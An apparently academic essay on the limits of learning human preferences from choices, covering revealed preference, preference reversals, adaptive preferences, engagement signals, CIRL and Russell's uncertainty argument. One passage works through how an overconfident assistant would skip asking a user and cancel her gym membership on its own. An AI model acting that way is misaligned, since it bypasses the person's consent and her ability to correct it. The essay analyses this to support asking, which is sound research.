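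Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, begin by ranking x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose Dana can order her afternoon snack at nine in the morning or buy it at four. She picks fruit over crisps at nine but crisps over fruit at four, and at both times she picks either of them over rice cakes. Bernheim and Rangel would rank both fruit and crisps above rice cakes, but would not rank fruit and crisps against each other.

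The resulting ranking cannot go round in a circle, as long as Dana chooses something from every menu. Suppose it put x above y, y above z, and z above x, and she were offered all three. Each option ranks below another on the menu, so she couldn't choose any of them, which contradicts the assumption that she always chooses something.

Bernheim and Rangel show that no other standard can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. But their standard doesn't rank fruit against crisps, which is the ranking Dana's assistant needs. It also can't identify a mistake that someone makes every time. If a shopper always pays extra for branded tablets, at every price and in every shop, the standard ranks them above identical cheaper ones.

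To go further, Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard choices that other evidence makes suspect, for example because the person misunderstood the options. The analyst could discard Dana's choices at four o'clock because hunger clouds her judgment, which would rank fruit above crisps, or discard her choices at nine because she has forgotten what hunger feels like, which would rank crisps first. Psychologists could measure how much hunger affects her choices, but not whether it distorts her view of crisps or helps her judge accurately how good they will taste. The analyst has to decide that, and the decision is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer cannot avoid.

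Sometimes the assumption is easy to accept. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) that choices can reveal mistakes if the analyst adds a plausible assumption about what the person is trying to achieve. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads four times. Someone can have £10 if the next toss is heads or £9 if it is tails, and picks tails. Let p be the probability she gives to tails, and let u be the utility of the money. Her choice makes sense only if

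p × u(£9) > (1 − p) × u(£10)

If she prefers more money to less, u(£10) is larger than u(£9), so p must be more than one half. She therefore thinks tails is more likely than heads, which is false. The argument assumes only that she wants money and doesn't care which way up the coin lands. Someone who enjoys seeing tails would have made no mistake, but few people would take that possibility seriously.

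The coin example works because there is a correct probability to compare with her belief. There is no correct amount of enthusiasm for crisps.

### Is there a rational person inside?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise the whole search for people's true preferences. Economists "purify" preferences when they treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this implicitly divides a person into an inner rational agent and a psychological shell that stops the agent from getting what it wants. They find this division psychologically and philosophically problematic.

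Dana's snack choices give us reason to doubt that she has a true utility. Even with perfect information about salt, calories and how she will feel at five, unlimited attention and faultless logic, she might still want fruit at nine and crisps at four. Neither choice would rest on a false belief or a bad inference, so correcting her errors would not reveal which snack she "really" prefers. Insisting that one of them must be her true preference assumes that an inner Dana has already ranked the snacks.

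This criticism is strong against the idea that everyone has a complete, consistent set of preferences waiting to be discovered, but much weaker against correcting particular mistakes. Sam wanted avocado, and the spoon held wasabi. To say that he got something he didn't want, we only need to know what he wanted and what was on the spoon, not what else a rational Sam would prefer.

People can also criticise their own preferences. Osmani describes Sen's idea of a meta-ranking, in which people ask whether they would rather have different preferences. Bob may want a cigarette and wish that he didn't. His own wish gives an assistant a reason to help him quit that doesn't depend on any theory of an inner agent. But the wish isn't automatically more authentic than the craving. A man who enjoys his undemanding job may wish he were ambitious only because his father keeps telling him to be.

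### Preferences that people form as they choose

People may often have no settled preference until someone asks them to choose. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced some of the best evidence for this in experiments on gambling, beginning in the early 1970s. They offered people pairs of bets with similar average winnings, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. An invented pair shows the pattern:

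| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings | Lowest price she would sell it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 90% | £10 | £9 | £8 |
| Long shot | 20% | £45 | £9 | £12 |

The woman in this example picks the safe bet when asked which she would rather play, but names a higher price for the long shot when asked what each is worth to her. Many people in the experiments reversed their preferences in the same way. A likely explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price in pounds draws attention to the prize, which is also in pounds.

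Her answers could cost her money. Suppose she owns the long shot. She would swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers to play, and then sell the safe bet for £8. If she would also pay £12 to buy a long shot, she could buy hers back. She would then own what she started with and be £4 poorer.

A system that learned from her choices would give the safe bet the higher reward, while one that learned from her prices would give it to the long shot. Rankings could conflict in the same way when one group of annotators compares answers and another scores them. People may have no preference before they are asked, so the designer can't assume that one of the methods distorts a preference they already had.

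Some economists draw a less radical conclusion. Charles Plott suggested in 1996 that people have coherent preferences but must discover them, and that they will do so given enough practice and good enough reasons to choose carefully. This is plausible for everyday choices such as what to have for lunch, but less so for decisions such as whether to have a child, which few people make often enough to practise.

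Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. First, the person evaluates each option by several standards, such as cost and comfort. Then they weigh the standards against each other, in a way that may depend on the situation. Finally, they act on the result. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to weigh the standards, so a single reward can represent their preferences well enough.

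Sometimes people can't weigh one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to one should make the person prefer it. But a person who is torn about emigrating will probably still be torn if offered £100 to stay.

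A single reward function can't represent this. Reading "torn" as "equal" gives

r(stay) = r(leave)

r(stay with £100) = r(leave)

so staying with £100 must have the same reward as staying without it. But the person obviously prefers to have the £100. A reward model trained on these comparisons would have to misrepresent at least one of them.

Keeping separate scores avoids the contradiction. Suppose staying scores 8 for freedom and 2 for security, and leaving scores 1 and 8. The £100 raises the security score for staying to 2.1. Staying with the money is then better than staying without it, since it scores the same on freedom and higher on security, but neither beats leaving on both scores. A system that represented the choice like this could tell the user that the choice is hard, instead of picking an option at random or claiming without grounds that one is better.

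If people form preferences as they choose, whoever words the question helps to shape those preferences. A chatbot that asks "Shall I be honest, or kind?" will get different answers from one that asks "Do you want the full picture?", and its designer can't defend either question as merely recording what users already wanted. The effect of wording has limits, since no phrasing will make people indifferent to having their hand burned.

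### Value that isn't preference

A designer might also decide that preferences, however well informed, are the wrong target. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sets out several things an AI system could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He sees some practical advantages in revealed preferences, because a system can observe behaviour directly and respond without waiting for instructions. But behaviour provides little evidence of what people prefer in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies. More importantly, he doesn't see why preferences should have authority just because people's behaviour reveals them.

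Gabriel gives three reasons for doubt. First, people sometimes prefer things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction, extreme impatience or a wish to hurt themselves. Second, they have preferences about other people's lives, including whom others sleep with, and some want to see others fail. A system that automatically counted these preferences could restrict or harm the people they concern. Third, people's preferences adapt to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes Sen's remark that someone who has had a life of misfortune, with few opportunities and little hope, may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone who grew up with more.

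Better information would help with some harmful preferences, but not all. Gabriel points out that, on David Hume's view of reason, a perfectly informed and logical person can have any goal, including cruelty. He also mentions a person who devotes their life to counting blades of grass, even though it harms their health and relationships. Some philosophers call this irrational because the goal is worthless. Others deny that reason can judge goals, and those who think it can judge them disagree about which goals it supports.

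Adaptive preferences are particularly hard to detect from decision data. Suppose a website recommends training courses. A woman whose teachers told her that engineering was for boys never clicks on an engineering course, so the site stops showing them to her. Her clicks are consistent, she isn't tired or in a hurry, and if asked, she would sincerely say she wasn't interested. Showing her engineers' salaries might not change her mind. The objection to relying on her preferences is that she has learned to expect too little, which can't be seen in her choices.

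Critics worry about who gets to make this complaint. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, published an article on Sen's idea titled *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*. The worry is reasonable, because almost any preference is partly an adaptation. A runner who damages her knee and comes to love swimming has adapted, and it would be insulting to tell her that she doesn't really love it. The woman on the training site differs mainly in that her teachers closed off a possibility for no good reason. Anyone who says this is making a judgment about fairness and has to defend it as one.

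Gabriel considers aiming at people's interests instead, meaning what is good for them whether or not they choose it. He thinks there is fairly wide agreement that these include health, education, security and relationships. But interests are not a complete guide to what a system should do. Stealing might be in someone's interest, and a system that served everyone's interests would still need a way to settle conflicts between them. He therefore prefers principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. These do not require proof that objective values exist, because in practice a system can only follow people's beliefs about value.

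### Standards for a role

In a related proposal, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For example, a pupil using a homework tutor late at night may want the answer to a question more than anything else. A tutor aligned with that preference would supply the answer, but a hint usually serves the purpose of tutoring better. Teachers, parents and pupils could discuss when the tutor should give the answer anyway.

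This proposal changes what labels are evidence of. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that annotators usually answer narrow questions, such as how well a response follows its instructions. The labels are useful evidence about instruction-following, but designers go wrong when they treat them as a measure of what is good for the user overall, because a response can follow instructions perfectly and still be bad for the person who gave them. A reward model built from such labels may work well for that task, but there is little reason to expect it to guide an assistant well in other parts of the user's life.

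The proposal seems sensible for tutors, translators and medical assistants, whose human counterparts already have professional standards. It is vaguer for a general assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following the ideal of a good assistant, but people may disagree about that ideal as much as about anything else. Standards can also adapt to injustice, just as preferences can. Victorian households expected a good servant to accept their low status, and many servants would have agreed. The standards still have to come from the judgments of people who may be tired, rushed or misinformed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and don't report a system that works this way.

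### Which criticisms survive

How much of the case against decision data depends on there being a true utility? The table takes six decisions and asks whether each could mislead a system about what it is supposed to learn:

| Decision | If preference is only choice | If there is an informed preference | If people form preferences by choosing | If value isn't preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist calls a broken bone normal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
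| Sam eats wasabi, thinking it is avocado | Yes, if the record says "wasabi" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An annotator picks whichever answer comes first | Yes, if the record omits the order | Yes | Only if one answer was clearly better to her | Yes, if the other answer was better |
| The pantry's owner finishes a large bag of crisps | No | Yes, if he would reject this on reflection | There may be no fixed preference to get wrong | Yes, if it harms him |
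| A user gives flattering advice a thumbs-up | No | Yes, if she would object once she knew the facts | Yes, if the advice deceived her | Yes, if a good adviser would have disagreed |
| A woman never looks at engineering courses | No | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Yes |

Two kinds of criticism hold whatever preferences turn out to be. The first concerns factual errors, such as the radiologist's missed fracture, the answer that leaves out the risk of bleeding, and the wrong entries in an examination's answer key. The second concerns how designers interpret the record of people's decisions. A shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts did not reject them, and someone who replies to an offensive post is not necessarily asking to see more. Correcting these errors doesn't require a theory of true utility, and they account for a large share of the problems that researchers have documented.

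Doubts about whether there is a true utility are a bigger problem for criticisms based on impulse. When researchers estimate how much social media use comes from a lack of self-control, they treat the user's plans as the standard and their scrolling as the lapse. Someone who thinks that preferences are only choices has no obvious reason to favour the plans. But they can't ignore them either, because setting a limit on screen time or buying crisps in small bags is also a choice. These choices conflict with the impulsive ones on any of these views. A theory of preference adds a reason to favour one side, but Infante and colleagues' argument suggests that correct reasoning alone will often not supply that reason.

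The complaint about the engineering courses is the hardest to justify, because it relies on a standard of value that the woman herself might reject. A designer can avoid some of the difficulty by continuing to show her a few engineering courses, which doesn't require deciding what she really wants. If she isn't interested, seeing them is only a minor inconvenience.

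## What evidence could correct or replace decisions?

Asking people what they want is the most obvious way to correct what a system has inferred from their behaviour. The owner of the smart pantry, for example, could say that he wants only a few crisps. Designers can also model people's biases, reward results that a computer can check, or record how long people take to choose. The table lists other options.

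| Option | What it could add | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people what they want | Goals that don't show in their behaviour | People know their goals and can express them |
| Interpret behaviour through one trusted signal | A common scale for clicks, replies and likes | The signal means what the designer thinks it means |
| Survey a small sample | A check on what a behaviour usually means | The same pattern holds for other people and at later times |
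| Ask for reasons, or infer motives | Why an option won, and sometimes how much it mattered | The stated or inferred reason is the real one |
| Keep the system uncertain | A reason for it to ask before acting | The true explanation is among those it considers |
| Start from principles | Protection against errors that most people share | The principles are right |

### Describing preferences or showing them

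People may convey what they want better through choices than through words, even when they are trying to explain it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested this with 267 adults in the United States. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the person's choices and another copy the person's instructions. Both copies then predicted what the person would choose from 13 new pairs. The agents' picks could determine the person's bonus, so people had good reason to write useful instructions.

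| Information given to the agent | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote after seeing the person's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they were difficult or designed to reveal unusual attitudes to risk. Two easy choices, in which one lottery was clearly better or paid much more on average, were not enough. Similarly, we can't learn anything about how the emergency room doctor weighs the risks from her obvious cases.

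Instructions seem to do worse than choices mostly because of how people write them. Instructions by an AI that had seen the same choices did almost as well as the choices, so words could have conveyed the information. People's own instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's. Choices also had a larger advantage over instructions for people whose preferences were harder to summarise. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but also prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. Standard theory rules this out, because the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four patterns like this in each person's choices. The advantage of choices was about six percentage points larger among people who showed all four than among those who showed none.

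Instructions still worked better than choices for 28% of people, while choices worked better for 46%. People were poor at telling which worked better for them. When the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of people picked the more accurate one to act for them, which is not clearly better than chance.

The experiment uses later choices as the standard for judging how well people described their preferences. A woman who writes "always take the higher average" and then keeps picking the safer lottery will appear to have described her preferences badly, although she may have described them well and then lost her nerve. The result therefore shows that earlier choices predict later ones, but not which lotteries were better for people. Similarly, a record of what the pantry's owner ate would predict what he will eat next much better than his instructions would. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that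 a person's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences differ.

A study of office email has the same limitation. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people to compare imaginary emails and choose which they would rather have an AI help them write. The effort of writing an email predicted their choices and its urgency did not, yet people ranked urgency as the most important factor. A rule based on their rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted every factor equally and 61.3% for one that used weights inferred from choices.

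People may have considered urgency even though its average effect was zero. They wanted AI help more with urgent emails that were routine than with urgent emails that were unfamiliar, so urgency may make people more likely to use AI for routine emails and less likely to use it for unfamiliar ones. This pattern was not statistically significant, but it would have been hard to detect with only 16 imaginary emails.

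Some questions about what people want get more useful answers than others. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from AI answers with their ratings of 29,347 answers. People who gave an attribute such as creativity high priority tended to prefer answers from models that other people found strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on measures of the attribute calculated from the text. Concrete requests were more informative: people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings. Even so, information about the individual improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11.

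Asking people what they want looks much more effective when the results are judged against their own answers. *Compass* (2026) prompts people to reflect on what they want while they browse a social media feed. In a trial, 49.3% of the content its users saw matched what they had asked to see more of, compared with 20.3% for people using a version without the prompts. The feed with prompts followed instructions better, which is worthwhile, but the instructions could still have been bad for the people who gave them.

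### Trusting one signal

A company that can't interview all of its millions of users can look for behaviour whose meaning is fairly clear. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each item. They infer it from everything the user does, using one trusted signal as an anchor for the rest. They tried this on Twitter's notifications, using the "See less often" button as the anchor and assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

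Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications and users value half of them. Users press the button on 50, all of which must be among the 500 unwanted ones, so the button catches one unwanted notification in ten. If users reply to 50 notifications and press the button on 4 of those, the 4 presses stand for about 40 unwanted notifications, which leaves 10 that users valued. In general:

share valued = 1 − (share of these items on which users press the button ÷ share of unwanted items on which users press it)

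This calculation goes wrong if people are more likely to press the button after opening a notification, as Twitter's users were. Suppose users open 400 notifications, of which 100 are unwanted, and 40 of the 50 presses come from those. The button then catches 40% of the unwanted notifications that users open, instead of 10%. If people must open a notification before they can reply to it or like it, the correction changes all the estimates:

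| Behaviour | Notifications | Also pressed "See less often" | Share valued, ignoring the effect of opening | Share valued, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 400 | 40 | 0% | 75% |
| Replying | 50 | 4 | 20% | 80% |
| Liking | 100 | 4 | 60% | 90% |

The results on real data were similar. When Milli and colleagues left out the effect of opening, most behaviour seemed to be evidence that users did not value a notification. When they included it, the probability that a user valued a notification was 65% after a click and 93% after a reply, starting from 50%.

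The method assumes that the anchor carries some information about value whatever else the user does, that it does not influence the user's other behaviour, and that pressing it means the same thing in every case. Likes would be a poor anchor because people also like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

The designers also have to supply numbers that nobody has measured. Milli and colleagues estimated how often people open notifications they don't value by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's. They judged the results by whether the order of the behaviours seemed reasonable, and did not check them against what users said.

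The figure for replies shows why such a check matters. Epstein and colleagues found that in later years people on X often replied to posts to object to them. Someone who writes an angry reply may never press "See less often", so this method would count the post as valued. Temptation is also hard to detect with this anchor, because people rarely use it when they are tempted, just as the pantry's owner wouldn't press such a button on his crisps.

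### Learning from a small survey

Kleinberg et al. propose asking a small sample of people for their considered opinion, learning how it relates to their behaviour, and using that relationship to estimate everyone else's opinion from their behaviour. For example, a video site could ask people the next day whether they were glad to have watched something. Suppose 80% of those who finished a cooking lesson say yes, but only 30% of those who finished a compilation of celebrity arguments. A user who finishes 10 lessons and 20 compilations in a month seems to prefer the compilations by two to one. At the survey's rates, she would probably be glad to have watched about 8 of the lessons and 6 of the compilations.

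A few hundred answers can be enough for this. With 200 answers about each kind of video, chance makes each percentage uncertain by about 6 points either way. The lessons would still be slightly ahead if their percentage were 6 points too high and the other were 6 points too low.

But the averages may not apply to her. The 30% could come from a quarter of viewers who are glad to have watched 60% of the compilations they finish and three quarters who are glad to have watched 20%. If she belongs to the first group, she is probably glad to have watched 12 of hers, and the site should keep recommending them. Kleinberg et al. suggest learning separate rules for different groups. Fifty-year-old pantry owners might deeply regret eating more than a handful of crisps a week, while teenage athletes might have fewer regrets.

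The proposal also assumes that the relationship between behaviour and opinion stays the same, but using that relationship to rank videos could change it. If the site promotes lessons that people finish, their makers may add cliffhangers to keep people watching, and the share of viewers who are glad they watched could fall from 80% to 50%. The site would overestimate the lessons' value until it ran another survey.

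Kleinberg and colleagues describe a less ambitious use of surveys, to check whether changes that increase use also leave people more satisfied. If they do, the company can rely on its plentiful data about use, and if they don't, it should rely on that data less. Comparing different kinds of behaviour can show where to check. If people constantly click on a certain kind of article but rarely read to the end, the clicks may be mostly impulse. Reading to the end is also a biased measure, so the company still needs some other evidence of what people want.

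A survey about one video is easier to answer than a survey about priorities, because people only need to know whether they are glad they just watched it, not what drives their choices. Their answers can still be wrong, as when someone is grateful for advice that confirmed a false belief. People who reply to surveys may also differ from those who don't.

### Asking why

A comparison of two clips shows which one a person prefers, but not whether the other was slightly worse or dangerous. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, therefore also ask people for a reason. The task is to drive a simulated racing car. The system first learns an imitation of the driving environment from old recordings. A user drives in this imitation for a few minutes, where leaving the track does no harm, and then compares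 pairs of clips from the drive. For each pair, the user says which clip is better and whether either is unsafe, for instance because the car goes onto the grass.

The reason for a preference changes the label the reward model learns from. An ordinary preference for clip A might get a label of 0.75, while a preference for A because B is unsafe might get a label of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that best fits a label of 0.75 is log(0.75 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.1. No finite gap fits a label of 1 best, because widening the gap always improves the fit a little. The gap therefore keeps growing until training ends or other comparisons counteract it.

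In experiments with real users, giving safety as a reason could make the driving significantly safer, although performance or another aspect of safety sometimes got worse. But designers choose the numbers in the labels, so the reward model learns that safety mattered to the user, not how much it mattered.

Anyone can check whether a car was on the grass, but reasons that describe a person's own mind are harder to trust. Wu's participants often defended answers they had rejected. When Lai and colleagues asked people to justify each choice as they made it, people still mentioned urgency most often. Chen and colleagues found that people's reasons reflected how they perceived an answer more than its measurable features. Someone who says "I chose it because it was helpful" may be describing her impression honestly without knowing that the answer's length made it seem helpful.

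A system could also infer people's motives without asking them. In *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a record of someone's computer use, groups observations that may be connected, and suggests a motive for each group. It then repeats the process on its own suggestions. For example, a student might get a chatbot to do her homework, ask it about research careers, and have several overdue commitments. The homework request alone suggests that she wants the work finished, but all three observations together suggest that she may want to learn and have taken on too much. An assistant that understood this could set aside time for her to study.

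On a scale from −3 to 3, these inferred motives scored 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an existing method, but 1.30 for accuracy, compared with 1.72. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, because inferring a motive goes further beyond the evidence than describing behaviour. In a trial with 12 people, an assistant that used the inferred motives better met their underlying needs and was just as useful in the short term.

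This is promising, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that many motives fit the same record. The language model chooses among them using what it has learned about people in general, so its suggestions may be plausible but wrong about this student. An assistant should probably tell her what it has inferred so that she can object.

### Remaining uncertain

An assistant can also consider several explanations of a user's behaviour. *MindZero* (2026), for example, infers the user's beliefs and goals from behaviour and accounts for its uncertainty about them when deciding how to help.

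*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes uncertainty part of the system's objective. It describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the robot starts with probabilities for the possible reward functions and updates them as it watches the person act. The robot's aim is to serve the person, so if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee rather than to want coffee for itself.

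In this game, the person sometimes does better by teaching the robot than by acting naturally. Suppose a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one item of each kind is worth 1. If she makes two staples, a robot that expects her to do whatever is best at that moment infers only that θ is below 0.5. Its best guess is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she likes them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

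More generally, when staples are her favourite, she should make one of each if

1 + 50 > (2 + 90) × (1 − θ)

which means that θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By the same reasoning, when paperclips are her favourite she should do so if θ is below about 0.55. A system that reads her demonstration as an ordinary choice would conclude that θ is exactly 0.5.

In simulated navigation tasks with 500 sets of rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that demonstrations designed to teach led to better results than expert ones. The simulated teacher was an algorithm, so this doesn't show that people teach well. The robot did best when it treated its teacher as moderately rational. It learned nothing if it treated the teacher as random, and if it treated the teacher as perfect, too many reward functions predicted the same route. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse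 Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster way to solve such games that also relaxes the assumption that the person is rational.

Stuart Russell, who worked on both papers, argues that engineers should build AI systems this way in general. A system that is unsure of its objective has reason to treat people's decisions as evidence about it, to ask before acting, and to let people stop it. Suppose an assistant is considering cancelling a user's gym membership, and estimates a 60% chance that this would benefit her by 10 and a 40% chance that it would harm her by 20. Cancelling without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If she knows what is good for her, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will refuse whenever cancelling would be a mistake. If the assistant were already certain whether cancelling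 would benefit her, it would gain nothing by asking.

The argument for asking weakens if people make mistakes. If the user gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, asking is worth 3.2, which is still better than not asking. But if the assistant is 95% sure that she would benefit, cancelling without asking is worth 8.5 and asking is worth only 7.4, so the assistant would go ahead on its own. That may be reasonable if its confidence is justified, but a wrong model of how people choose can make it overconfident.

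Suppose an automated pantry assigns equal odds to its owner being better off by 1 with crisps and better off by 1 without them. It assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, so it predicts that he will eat crisps on 73% of evenings if they are good for him and on 27% if they aren't. Each evening he eats them multiplies the odds that they are good for him by about 2.7, so ten such evenings raise the odds to more than 20,000 to 1. But if he can't resist crisps, he would have eaten them in either case, and the ten evenings are no evidence of whether they are good for him. The pantry is almost certain because its choice model is wrong, and it therefore calculates that asking him would have almost no value.

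If the pantry's model treated temptation as an equally good explanation, its uncertainty would remain however many bags of crisps the owner finished. Kleinberg et al. recommend something similar, which they call a psychological uncertainty interval. The pantry could treat the fruit and vegetables he eats as things he wants, while allowing for several possible motives for eating the crisps. This is a sensible precaution, but it only guards against mistakes that the designers thought to include.

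### Starting from principles

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, think that engineers should avoid training systems to match observed human behaviour unless strictly necessary. They argue that more data doesn't remove distortions such as an unrepresentative sample, or an unrecorded cause that makes two unrelated things seem connected. People also react to the systems that learn from them, so a chatbot's earlier answers may affect which answers they prefer later. Once a model has learned such distortions, engineers can't easily separate them from everything else it has learned.

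Rodemann and colleagues would rather start from explicit principles. Most people agree that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but their choices often break this rule, especially when there are many options. A system could therefore ask only about A and B and about B and C, then infer the preference between A and C. This guarantees consistency and saves a question, but the answers may still be wrong. If the person had misread B, asking about A and C might have exposed the mistake. A principle can also be too strict, as Erna's refusal of the last apple showed.

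Their case study compares two ways of generating text from the same language model. DoubleExp produced text that was statistically closer to human writing, while contrastive search scored higher on a formula that rewards coherence and variety. Human judges favoured contrastive search for coherence 66% of the time. This is good evidence against judging text by how closely it resembles what people write. But it is an odd argument for relying less on observations of people, since the evidence that the formula was a better measure came from the judges' preferences.

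Rodemann and colleagues accept that learning from behaviour can be the best approach when the main goal is to perform well on a specific task. They also see less danger in using human reactions to correct a system after its release when tools help explain its decisions, because people can then see what they are changing. Choosing principles also requires evidence about what people do or want. A rule against stocking large bags of crisps would suit the pantry's owner, but nobody would know to write it without looking at his old receipts or asking him.
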